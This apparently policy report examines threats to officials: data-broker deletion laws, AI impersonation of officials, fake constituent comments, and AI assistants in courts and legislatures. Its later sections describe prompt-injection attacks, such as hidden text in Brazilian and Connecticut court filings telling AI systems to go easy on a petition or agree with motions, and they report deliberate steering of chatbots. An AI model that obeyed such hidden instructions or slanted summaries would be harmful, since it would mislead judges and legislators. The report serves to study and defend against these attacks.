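| Data covered | Home address and unpublished phone number | These and more, such as personal email, number plates and children's schools | Most data that brokers hold, but not public records |
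| How to request deletion | Notice to each company | Notice to each company or agency, which court administrators can send for a judge | One request on a state website |
| Time allowed | Ten business days | 72 hours | Brokers must check for requests every 45 days |
| Penalty | At least $1,000 per violation | Damages for knowingly defying a court order | $200 per request per day |

The federal act also forbids data brokers from knowingly selling a judge's protected data, even if the judge has not sent a notice. It exempts news reports and other speech on matters of public concern.

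California opened its website to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests in August. The requests reach only brokers that register with the state. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports a settlement with an Iowa company that allegedly failed to register.

### Extending protection to legislators

The Daniel Anderl Act does not cover members of Congress. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have proposed giving them similar rights. In 2025 Senator Ron Wyden tried to pass a bill that would protect everyone in the country, but Cruz blocked it, arguing that the bill could make it harder to know where sexual predators lived. Cruz also blocked a narrower Wyden bill covering federal and state officials, their staff, and survivors of domestic violence and sexual assault.

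Legislators' home addresses are harder to protect than judges' because voters have a reason to know them. Most legislators must live in the state or district they represent, and a rival candidate may want to check that they do. An election office could verify the address privately and publish only the district, although the public would then have to trust that office.

### Sales to foreign adversaries

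Two federal measures restrict who can buy the data. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data includes whether someone serves in the armed forces.

A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, applies to more sellers and initially covered six countries. It generally applies only to large datasets, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, but it covers any amount of sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government or military personnel. For example, a broker could not lawfully sell a Chinese company the health records of even ten colonels if it advertised them as military personnel's records.

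The Duke team's Asian purchase shows the main weakness. Singapore is not on the Justice Department's list of countries of concern, so a broker could still sell to a buyer there if the contract forbids resale to a listed country, and a front company would readily sign that contract. Neither measure stops a broker from selling to an American who wants to pressure a judge.

### The litigation over Daniel's Law

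Data companies argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and punishes them even when they are not at fault. In 2024 Harvey Bartle, a federal judge from Pennsylvania, refused to dismiss dozens of Atlas's lawsuits. He was hearing them because every federal judge in New Jersey had stepped aside. Bartle thought that liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional, so he read the law as requiring at least negligence.

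The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, asked the state's Supreme Court whether that reading was correct. Justice Pierre-Louis (2026), writing for a unanimous court in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, answered on 12 August that it was not. The 2020 version of the law required fault for damages, but legislators removed that requirement in 2022. A company that misses the deadline is therefore liable even if it tried to comply. The court left the First Amendment question to the Third Circuit.

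Free speech experts thought the answer had probably doomed the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. On 18 September the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits while it considered the appeal, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

On 27 October another federal appeal court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, noted that the ruling could influence the then-pending New Jersey case. But West Virginia let officials sue without first asking a company to remove their data, so a company could be liable before it knew that an address belonged to a police officer. New Jersey requires notice first, which largely avoids this problem and makes its law easier to defend. Its ten-day deadline is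 more vulnerable, because the Third Circuit worried that companies in a hurry might remove lawful material too.

A New Jersey state senator has proposed changes to save Daniel's Law (Baranauckas, 2025, *NJ Sen. Seeks Fix For Daniel's Law Amid Legal Challenges*). Restoring a negligence requirement and allowing more time would address the companies' best arguments without removing the protection.

### Public records that nobody can delete

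Suppose a state senator persuades every broker to delete her data. An outsider with an AI system can still study her work:

| Source that remains | What AI might infer | How an outsider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of votes | She usually follows the sheriffs' association on policing | Win over the association first |
| Speeches and interviews | Her brother's addiction shaped her views on drug policy | Choose an argument, or an emotional appeal |
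| Event notices and photographs | She attends the same church breakfast each month | Arrange a meeting, or an attack |
| Recordings of hearings | How she speaks and which staff she relies on | Impersonate her to those staff |

Researchers at ETH Zurich tested this kind of inference in 2023 by giving the language model GPT-4 comments by 520 Reddit users. Its first guess about traits such as location, income and sex was right about 85 percent of the time, judged against answers people had worked out. Officials choose their public words more carefully than Reddit users do, but they also leave much more text to analyze.

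Predicting decisions is harder. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model that correctly predicted about 72 percent of US Supreme Court justices' votes over two centuries, only a few points better than simple rules of thumb. Newer models may do better. Even a perfect forecast would not show an attacker how to change a vote, although it would help identify the pivotal member.

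Since 2019, France has banned using judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional conduct, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban may discourage commercial profiling, but a foreign intelligence service can ignore it. It would also threaten French versions of useful research, such as the study of how economics courses changed American judges' rulings. The public needs to be able to find patterns in officials' decisions, so the better response is to warn officials what strangers can infer about them and to leave family details and routines out of official biographies.

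### Free speech and accountability

FIRE, a free speech group that supports the companies' challenge to Daniel's Law, points out in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that the law can forbid a company to publish an address that anyone can still find in public records. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected in *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) that West Virginia's law had no exception for news reporting and could discourage journalists from holding officials to account.

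Charles Kratovil, a journalist, discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours away. In 2025, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that Kratovil could name the town but that Daniel's Law could stop him from publishing the street address. Readers could still learn that the director lived far from the city he served. But a reporter investigating whether an official bought a house cheaply from a contractor may need to identify the house, so a news exception remains important.

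Political campaigns have a different complaint, because police officers and judges are also voters and donors. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal court upheld the law as applied to Sterling Data, a Democratic fundraising firm, even though the law restricted political speech.

The security case for protecting personal data is strongest for exact addresses, since people seldom need a judge's street number to criticise a ruling. Even the companies challenging Daniel's Law concede that it serves compelling interests, and EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged the Third Circuit to uphold it. A right to delete criticism or voting records would be much harder to justify, because an official could use it to hide misconduct.

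### Why protect only officials?

Officials have a special claim to data protection because frightening one judge can affect everyone whose rights depend on that judge's rulings. But a law that protects only officials leaves their friends and most of their relatives exposed. The Duke team bought contact details for 5,000 friends and family members of military personnel, any of whom could lead an attacker to an officer. Protecting officials separately also requires data brokers to learn who they are, and anyone who stole a file of their deletion requests would have a list of targets.

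General privacy laws avoid these problems but affect more businesses. New Jersey's data broker law, which took effect in June 2026, bans some sales of sensitive data about anyone. Regulators delayed registration until spring and agreed to consider complaints that the ban was unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that political data brokers wanted legislators to fix what they saw as serious flaws.

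A general law could also limit what a government buys. In *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, Joffe-Block (2026) reported allegations that brokers were breaking Maryland's strict privacy law by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies. A government that wants to intimidate a judge already has the judge's address in its tax records, so Daniel's Law would not hinder it. Restricting purchases of location data would at least make it harder for the government to learn, without a warrant, whom the judge meets.

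## Impersonation, invented constituents and proof of identity

Anyone who obtains an official's personal data can also use it to deceive people who trust that official. An *impersonator* poses as a colleague, superior or foreign counterpart. In an *account takeover*, the attacker controls a real person's account, so the message comes from the right address or number. An *invented constituent* is a member of the public who does not exist, or who exists but never agreed to the message sent in their name. Officials need different checks for each.

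### Posing as someone the official trusts

In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed Senator Ben Cardin to arrange a Zoom call. Cardin chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, probably because of AI. According to Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, the caller demanded to know whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and asked charged questions about the coming US election.

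These questions were out of character, so Cardin became suspicious and ended the call, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The caller may have wanted an embarrassing answer to use as propaganda, but there is no public sign that he got one. Kuleba was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible. An impersonator who asked only ordinary questions might have gone undetected for much longer.

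Impersonators were targeting legislators before AI video became convincing. In 2018 someone posing as a Latvian diplomat contacted Senator Jeanne Shaheen's staff about US sanctions on Russia and tried to set up a call with Latvia's foreign minister.

In May 2025 senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. SecurityWeek reported that the impersonator seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. According to The Wall Street Journal, the impersonator asked one legislator for a list of people whom President Trump might pardon. Public reports do not show what the recipients handed over, if anything.

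A month later someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. A State Department cable, described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, listed three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress among the targets. The impostor left voicemails for at least two people. KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the impostor was probably seeking access to information or accounts. One official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

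The impostor's display name was "marco.rubio@state.gov". It looked like a government email address, but Signal lets users type any name they like.

The FBI warned in May 2025 that impersonators of senior officials were using texts and AI voice messages to build trust before trying to get into their targets' accounts. In December it added that the activity dated back to 2023. Another warning in October 2026 mainly concerned fraud against voters and donors. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the scammers used AI to imitate candidates, campaigns and government bodies.

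### Taking over a real account

In February 2026 two German security agencies warned that attackers, probably working for a state, were trying to take over the Signal accounts of politicians, military officers, diplomats and journalists. In one version of the attack, the attacker posed as Signal's support staff and asked for a security code, which let the attacker register the account on another phone. In the other, the attacker persuaded the target to scan a code that linked the attacker's device to the account. The attacker could then read recent messages while the target kept access.

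Neither version requires AI or a flaw in Signal's encryption. A hijacked account also lets the attacker message every colleague in the victim's contacts, and those colleagues have little reason to doubt the messages. If a party coordinates its votes in a group chat, one hijacked account could expose who is wavering.

FBI agents briefed congressional staff on phone security after the Wiles case. Krebs on Security (2025) reported Senator Ron Wyden's complaint that the bureau was not doing enough to recommend stronger protections already built into most phones.

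### Testing AI-written letters on legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran an experiment in which they emailed state legislators as invented constituents. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes the experiment. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, which was OpenAI's best language model at the time, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

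Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students' emails. The gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and was not significant on gun control, health and education. One legislator became suspicious of a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

The experiment shows that most offices were not screening out machine-written letters. It does not show that legislators gave the letters any weight, since many offices answer mail as a courtesy. Current models rarely make mistakes like the one about Rebecca Johnson, so the gap would probably be smaller now, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model.

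Fake public comments also predate AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on internet regulation. Around 18 million were fake, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The fakes were easy to spot because only 6 percent of all comments were unique. With AI, a campaign can word every fake comment differently.

### The Southern California air board

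In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on two rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance. The district estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

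The proposed rules drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises AI-powered advocacy software, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and took credit for the result. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database.

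Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one of the emails thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted. Several others, in different people's names, came from the same CiviClick address. Staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and five answered. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, separately reached four people, who all denied sending the emails.

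The replies suggest that some messages were unauthorised, but five replies are far too few to show how common such messages were. Even if the five were a random sample, a result of three out of five would fit a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample probably was not random, because someone surprised by the district's question had more reason to answer it.

Nobody has established whether or how the campaign used AI. Clevinger denies using AI in this campaign, and CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. CiviClick's software can ask a supporter questions and write a personal letter from the answers.

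Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times when it asked who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This does not prove that Sempra paid for the emails.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and the region's chief federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

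In February 2026 campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (CleanTechnica, *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate*, 2026). Twenty-two elected officials later made a similar request (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*). Takemura found in March that no formal investigation had begun. By June the district had still not concluded that AI wrote the comments (Planning Magazine, *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*).

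The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten emails to the Bay Area's air regulator that the named senders had not authorised. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features, though AI may not have written them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently written in favour of a gas pipeline, and the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

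### California's new law

California's legislature responded with SB 1159, which passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and like most California laws it should take effect on 1 January. The law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). It also provides that AI systems do not count as members of the public under laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking.

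People may still use AI for their own letters and requests, as long as they do not contact an agency much more often than an ordinary person would. A tenant may therefore ask a chatbot to improve a letter, but it is less clear whether a researcher may use AI to send the same records request to 400 cities.

The ban covers false claims only if the sender used AI, which leaves a large gap. If Clevinger is right that this campaign did not use AI, the new ban would not have applied to it even if some messages were forged. The section containing the ban also sets no penalty of its own.

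The law lets agencies use detection tools that large AI companies must provide. But those tools cover only audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so they would be useless against 20,000 emails. They could help with a fake speaker at an online hearing.

### Checking a call or message

Officials have several ways to check that a caller or correspondent is genuine:

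| Check | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already on file | The usual holder of that number made the request | The attacker controls the phone line or account, or the official has no trusted number |
| A phrase agreed in person | The caller knows the phrase | Someone reveals it, or the two people have never met |
| A digital signature | The message came from the holder of a particular secret key, and nobody altered it | The attacker controls the device that holds the key, or the recipient trusts the wrong key |
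| A content provenance record | Which device or program made a file, and what edits followed | Most files have no record, and a screenshot can remove one |

Calling back is the easiest check and would probably have exposed all the impersonators described above. Cardin's staff could have phoned the Ukrainian embassy before the Zoom call. The official has to find the number independently, because an impersonator can supply one they control. After an account takeover, calling back through the same app may only reach the attacker, so the official should use a different channel.

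A less obvious weakness of agreed phrases is that an attacker with good voice cloning can get the phrase from one party and use it on the other in a few minutes. Suppose a minister and a general have agreed on a phrase. The attacker phones the general in the minister's voice, and the general asks for the phrase. The attacker makes an excuse, phones the minister in the general's voice, asks for the phrase, and calls the general back with it.

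A *digital signature* avoids that problem because the secret never leaves the sender's device. The device holds a private key, a very large secret number, and the sender publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. The recipient's software checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one word of the message has changed. An AI system that imitates a general's voice perfectly still can't produce the general's signature without the private key.

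The recipient needs to know who owns the public key. Signal would have encrypted a conversation with the Rubio impostor just as securely as one with Rubio himself. A legislature or army could solve this by issuing keys in person and keeping its own directory, but that would not cover foreign ministers, journalists or constituents.

*Content provenance records* are signed information about origin, attached to photographs, recordings and videos. Under California's timetable, as the committee described it in June 2026, large AI companies must mark what their systems generate from mid-2026, large platforms must show the records from early 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders must add them from early 2028. An attacker can avoid the marks by using a model from a developer that does not add them. For years to come, a missing record will therefore be weak evidence about whether a video is real.

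### Checking constituents

None of these checks works well for mass correspondence, because an office cannot phone 20,000 people and has no agreed phrase with any of them. Agencies usually rely on weaker tests. The US government's comment website used reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, according to the White House's *Modernizing the regulatory comment process* (2024). This test does not show whether a person is using someone else's name.

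Checking addresses has the same limit, because the disputed air board emails carried real residents' names, and data brokers sell the matching addresses. A better test is to email each supposed sender a link and count the comment only if they click it. This works if the agency already has the person's email address, but if the sender supplies it, software can create an inbox and click the link.

AI detectors estimate whether AI wrote a letter, but an office mostly needs to know whether a real constituent sent it. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were close to 90 percent accurate in 2023. If 10,000 people write their own letters and a detector wrongly flags a tenth of them, an office that trusts it will ignore 1,000 genuine constituents. The detector will also flag people who used AI to express their own views, and miss forged letters that a person wrote.

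Identity checks would stop most forgeries, but they would hurt people with good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may want to criticise a local factory without the employer finding out. California's open-meeting law lets people comment without giving a name, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, objected that officials could not tell real comments from artificial ones without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a critic to be an AI system and ignore the request or comment.

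Stricter checks also make it harder to take part. Online commenting opened public meetings to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities, and each extra step will deter some of them. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and public participation, suggested in Planning Magazine that agencies could verify people and then let them comment anonymously. That would protect commenters from employers and neighbours, but they would still have to trust the agency with a list of who said what.

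Agencies could avoid much of the conflict between anonymity and proof of identity by treating arguments differently from claims about public support. If a comment points out that a heat pump would overload the wiring in older flats, staff can check this without knowing who wrote it. But to check a claim that 20,000 residents oppose a rule, they need to know who those people are. An agency could therefore read every comment, anonymous or not, but count only verified ones as evidence of public opinion.

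Agencies could also check a random sample before the vote, provided enough people answer. Estimating the share of unauthorised messages to within five percentage points takes roughly 380 replies. At the air district's response rate of roughly 3 percent, staff would have had to contact about 13,000 people. Phoning a smaller sample and trying each person several times would give a more reliable answer.

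Kreps and Kriner suggested that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail. Polls are harder to flood because the pollster chooses whom to ask. They also make it harder for officials to dismiss real opposition as fake, which is tempting when some of the critical letters are forged.

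## AI assistants used by officials

A legislator's office that receives 20,000 emails about a bill may ask an AI assistant to summarise them. The legislator then depends on the assistant as well as the senders, so anyone who can slant its summaries can influence the legislator without sending an email.

### How widely officials use AI assistants

In October and November 2025, a working group backed by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten US states. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* reports that all 13 used the technology in some way and saw saving time as its main benefit. They agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". All were early adopters, so the interviews do not show how common such use is.

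Marques reports in *Prompt injection* that every labour court in Brazil uses Galileu, a tool that helps judges and staff draft rulings. TRT-4, the regional labour court that built Galileu, runs training on using it to produce decisions. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin describes LexIA, which loads case files directly into a language model for a state court in Mato Grosso.

Legislatures and armed forces have bought assistants too. The US House of Representatives began offering Microsoft's Copilot to its staff in September 2025. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Access alone is weak evidence of how often anyone relies on the answers for an important decision.

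Outsiders often cannot tell whether an official uses AI. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, warns lawyers that US courts take different approaches to AI-assisted review of briefs, and that these approaches are not always public.

### Four ways an assistant can carry influence

| Route | Who is responsible | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant in the model | Nobody intends it; it comes from training | Summaries of policing bills favour one side's framing | Swap the two sides and compare the answers |
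| Deliberate shaping | The provider, or whoever runs the tool for the institution | A standing instruction to describe emergency powers favourably | Inspect the standing instructions; compare another supplier's answers |
| Planted sources | An outsider | The assistant repeats a false report that it found online | Check who published the source |
| Hidden instructions | The author of a document | A summary leaves out the weak points of a legal brief | Compare what the tool received with what a person can see |

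*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in a document so that an AI system reading it will follow them. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and may treat part of the document as a command.

Deliberate shaping of a chatbot's answers has already happened in public. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy, but a slight preference for one side of a single bill might go unnoticed for months.

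Evidence is mixed on how often chatbots repeat false claims from planted sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network about a third of the time. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found that they did so about 5 percent of the time, mainly on questions that few reliable sources covered. Reliable sources may well be scarce, too, when an official asks about a local contract or an obscure regulation.

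### Whether slanted models change opinions and decisions

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested a model's own slant separately from deliberate steering. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute chat with a model or to no chat. Most of the models leaned clearly left or right on the topic. The researchers told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

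The models told to argue for a side moved participants 10.6 percentage points further towards it than the models without such instructions, which had no detectable effect (an estimate of −0.2 points). Three minutes is short compared with a clerk's daily use, although the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that covert persuasion builds up.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested whether chatbots affect people's decisions as well as their opinions. About 300 Democrats and Republicans used a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while dividing up a city budget as if they were the mayor. Those with a slanted chatbot tended to shift spending towards its side, even when they belonged to the other party. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to be partisan, so this too is evidence about deliberately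 slanted chatbots.

Both experiments suggest that officials should worry more about who controls an assistant's instructions than about the politics it picked up in training. But the participants were members of the public, and neither experiment tested summaries that omit one side's best argument, which may be the more likely problem in an office. Such omissions are harder to resist than an argument because a reader cannot weigh a fact that the summary left out.

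A model's slant also depends on the task. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to answer survey questions as voters, and to vote as legislators and Supreme Court justices. The models gave consistently liberal answers to the survey questions but were much less predictable on 1,749 court cases, where they typically sided about equally often with the usual positions of Republican and Democratic appointees. Every model still fell to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy on a statistical scale of the justices' votes. A court that tested an assistant only with a political questionnaire would therefore learn little about how it handles cases.

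### The Romanian test

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six commercial models 15 real Romanian law proposals and asked each model to write the official explanatory memorandum, the document that justifies a bill. Each model made five attempts at each bill, producing 450 memoranda. Another AI model then scored how close each one came to the real memorandum, on a scale from 1 to 5.

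| Model | Average closeness to the official memorandum |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 |

The models did best on bills that followed a familiar template, such as those that put an EU directive into national law. They did worst on unusual political proposals, such as one that earmarked money for a particular religious institution. For these proposals, they produced plausible reasons that had no basis in the real case. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu concluded that the models' lack of context was a greater risk to legislators than a stable political slant.

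The scores are less reassuring than they look. The AI judge never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer answers, and stronger models have appeared since. More importantly, an explanatory memorandum presents the case for a bill, so a model that reproduces it well can guess what the bill's sponsors would say, but may not be able to give a legislator balanced advice. No legislators took part, so the test also cannot show whether they would have caught the invented details.

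Few kinds of legislation are further from a familiar template than an emergency decree. If the Romanian pattern holds, assistants will be least reliable on votes on such decrees, where a gatekeeper matters most.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for severance pay and overtime. The worker's two lawyers had hidden from human readers of the petition an instruction for any AI system to contest it only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. According to Sagin, who chairs a state bar association's AI commission, the judge fined the lawyers jointly about R$84,250, a tenth of the sum claimed. The judge held that filing the petition completed the offence, whether or not the instruction worked. The instruction did not affect the defence, because the defendant never filed one.

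The wording suggests the lawyers were mainly targeting their opponent, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. But Sagin points out that the court's tool could also have read the instruction.

Accounts of the discovery differ. In a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), the court that built Galileu said the tool detected the hidden text, kept it out of its analysis and alerted the user. The judge then examined the text himself before deciding what to do. Sagin credits the judge with noticing irregularities in the document, and found little public evidence that Brazilian court tools filter hidden text automatically. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the judge had to make the text visible to check an alert. The court also has an interest in showing that its tool works.

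In the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a self-represented plaintiff filed motions with hidden text instructing any AI system to agree with the motions. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* attributes the discovery to someone working for the court.

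The plaintiff, who had received orders consisting only of the word "DENIED", claimed to be auditing the court to find out whether anyone had read the motions. Spader did not believe this, partly because the plaintiff kept hiding messages after being warned. On 6 August he withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically but let the case continue with paper filings.

The instructions addressed any AI system that might read the filings, whether the court's or the other side's. They could not have affected a ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. 404 Media uploaded one of the motions to ChatGPT, which recommended denying the motion and replied that it had ignored the hidden text. This was a single test of a crude attempt, so other models or better-disguised instructions might give a different result.

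Connecticut's court rule on AI deals with unreliable output, such as invented cases, and does not mention hidden instructions. Spader relied instead on the duty of honesty to the court and the court's power to protect its own proceedings. He likened the hidden text to an ex parte communication, since the other side could neither see nor answer it (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*).

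Treating messages aimed at a judge's AI assistant as ex parte contact lets courts punish the tactic without waiting for new rules. It does less to prevent the tactic, because the ban on ex parte contact relies on judges to disclose what they receive, and they cannot disclose a message that only the assistant processed.

Other cases followed in Brazil. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused in June to suspend a lawyer's fines of R$32,800. In July the state's bar association suspended two lawyers while it investigated hidden commands in their petitions, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026). OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* reports that Galileu detected another prompt injection attempt in Bahia.

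On 1 October, Pontes (2026) reported in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* that Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands aimed at the court's AI systems. The lawyer was defending someone accused over the riots of 8 January 2023, when a crowd stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

These cases show that ordinary lawyers and litigants already try to use hidden instructions, in disputes with far lower stakes than control of a government. Courts learn only of detected attempts, so the success rate can't be estimated from these cases.

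### One assistant for a whole institution

When every office in a legislature uses the same assistant, a single fault reaches all of them. Suppose a chamber of 100 members would reject an emergency decree 52 to 48, but 40 of the 52 opponents read the assistant's summary, which omits a clause suspending court review. If the omission changes one in ten of those opponents' votes, four votes switch and the decree passes 52 to 48. If four suppliers had each served ten of those opponents, and only one supplier's tool had the fault, one vote would have switched and the decree would have failed 51 to 49.

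A human lobbyist seeking the same four votes would have to find the right members and persuade each of them, while whoever controls the assistant does not need to know who they are.

A shared tool also weakens members' checks on one another. Two legislators who compare notes and agree may take this as confirmation, even though both read the same summary. An error in that summary, like other shared errors, removes much of the protection of deciding as a group.

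Sharing a tool still has advantages. If Galileu worked as its builders say, one defence against hidden text protected every labour court in Brazil, including small ones that could not have built it themselves. Staff without an official tool may also use any free chatbot, with no logs or protection. A shared assistant is therefore safest when it handles routine work for everyone and important documents also go through a separate check.

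### Disclosure and logs

Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that hundreds of US judges have issued or amended orders on AI since 2023, when a Texas judge issued the first order on using AI to prepare court filings. Fewer judges say how they use AI themselves. Spader disclosed in his ruling that he used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities, which meant either party could have checked the translation.

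To be useful, disclosure has to name the tool and the task, not just say that "the court uses AI". A published policy could also answer the question that the Connecticut plaintiff claimed to be asking. Disclosure also tells attackers which system to target. That risk seems acceptable for courts, where the parties have a right to respond to whatever influences a decision, but a military headquarters has better reasons to keep its tools secret.

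Logs matter more when something has gone wrong, because investigators need to know which model answered, what instructions it had and which documents it read. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, recommended such records four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) also proposed that courts should:

- treat every filed document as untrusted data, never as a source of commands
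- separate text that a person can see from text that a person cannot, and keep the suspicious part for review instead of deleting it
- require summaries to cite the document and page behind each point
- record every court AI system and its exposure to manipulation in one national inventory
- write these requirements into new contracts and phase them into existing ones.

CNJ acknowledged that filters and human review have limits. A filter can block an answer that contains a password or looks like a verdict, but a summary can seem impartial and still reflect a hidden instruction. Human review can become a formality where caseloads are high, unless reviewers can trace each statement to its source. Tracing matters because fluent text gives a busy reader little reason to check it, even when it contains invented article numbers, as in the Romanian test.

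Logs of a legislator's questions to an AI assistant could reveal that she is wavering before a vote. If the executive branch runs the system, it could use the logs to learn which members to pressure. Each court and legislature should therefore hold its own logs and open them to an independent auditor only after a specific complaint or incident.

### Independent suppliers and tests for slant

The best protection against tampering with one supplier is to use several. LexIA's design lets the court switch between models such as Claude and Gemini, and the Pentagon has added other companies' models to GenAI.mil. But switching helps only if someone notices a problem, so an institution would need to run important documents through two models and have a person look into any differences.

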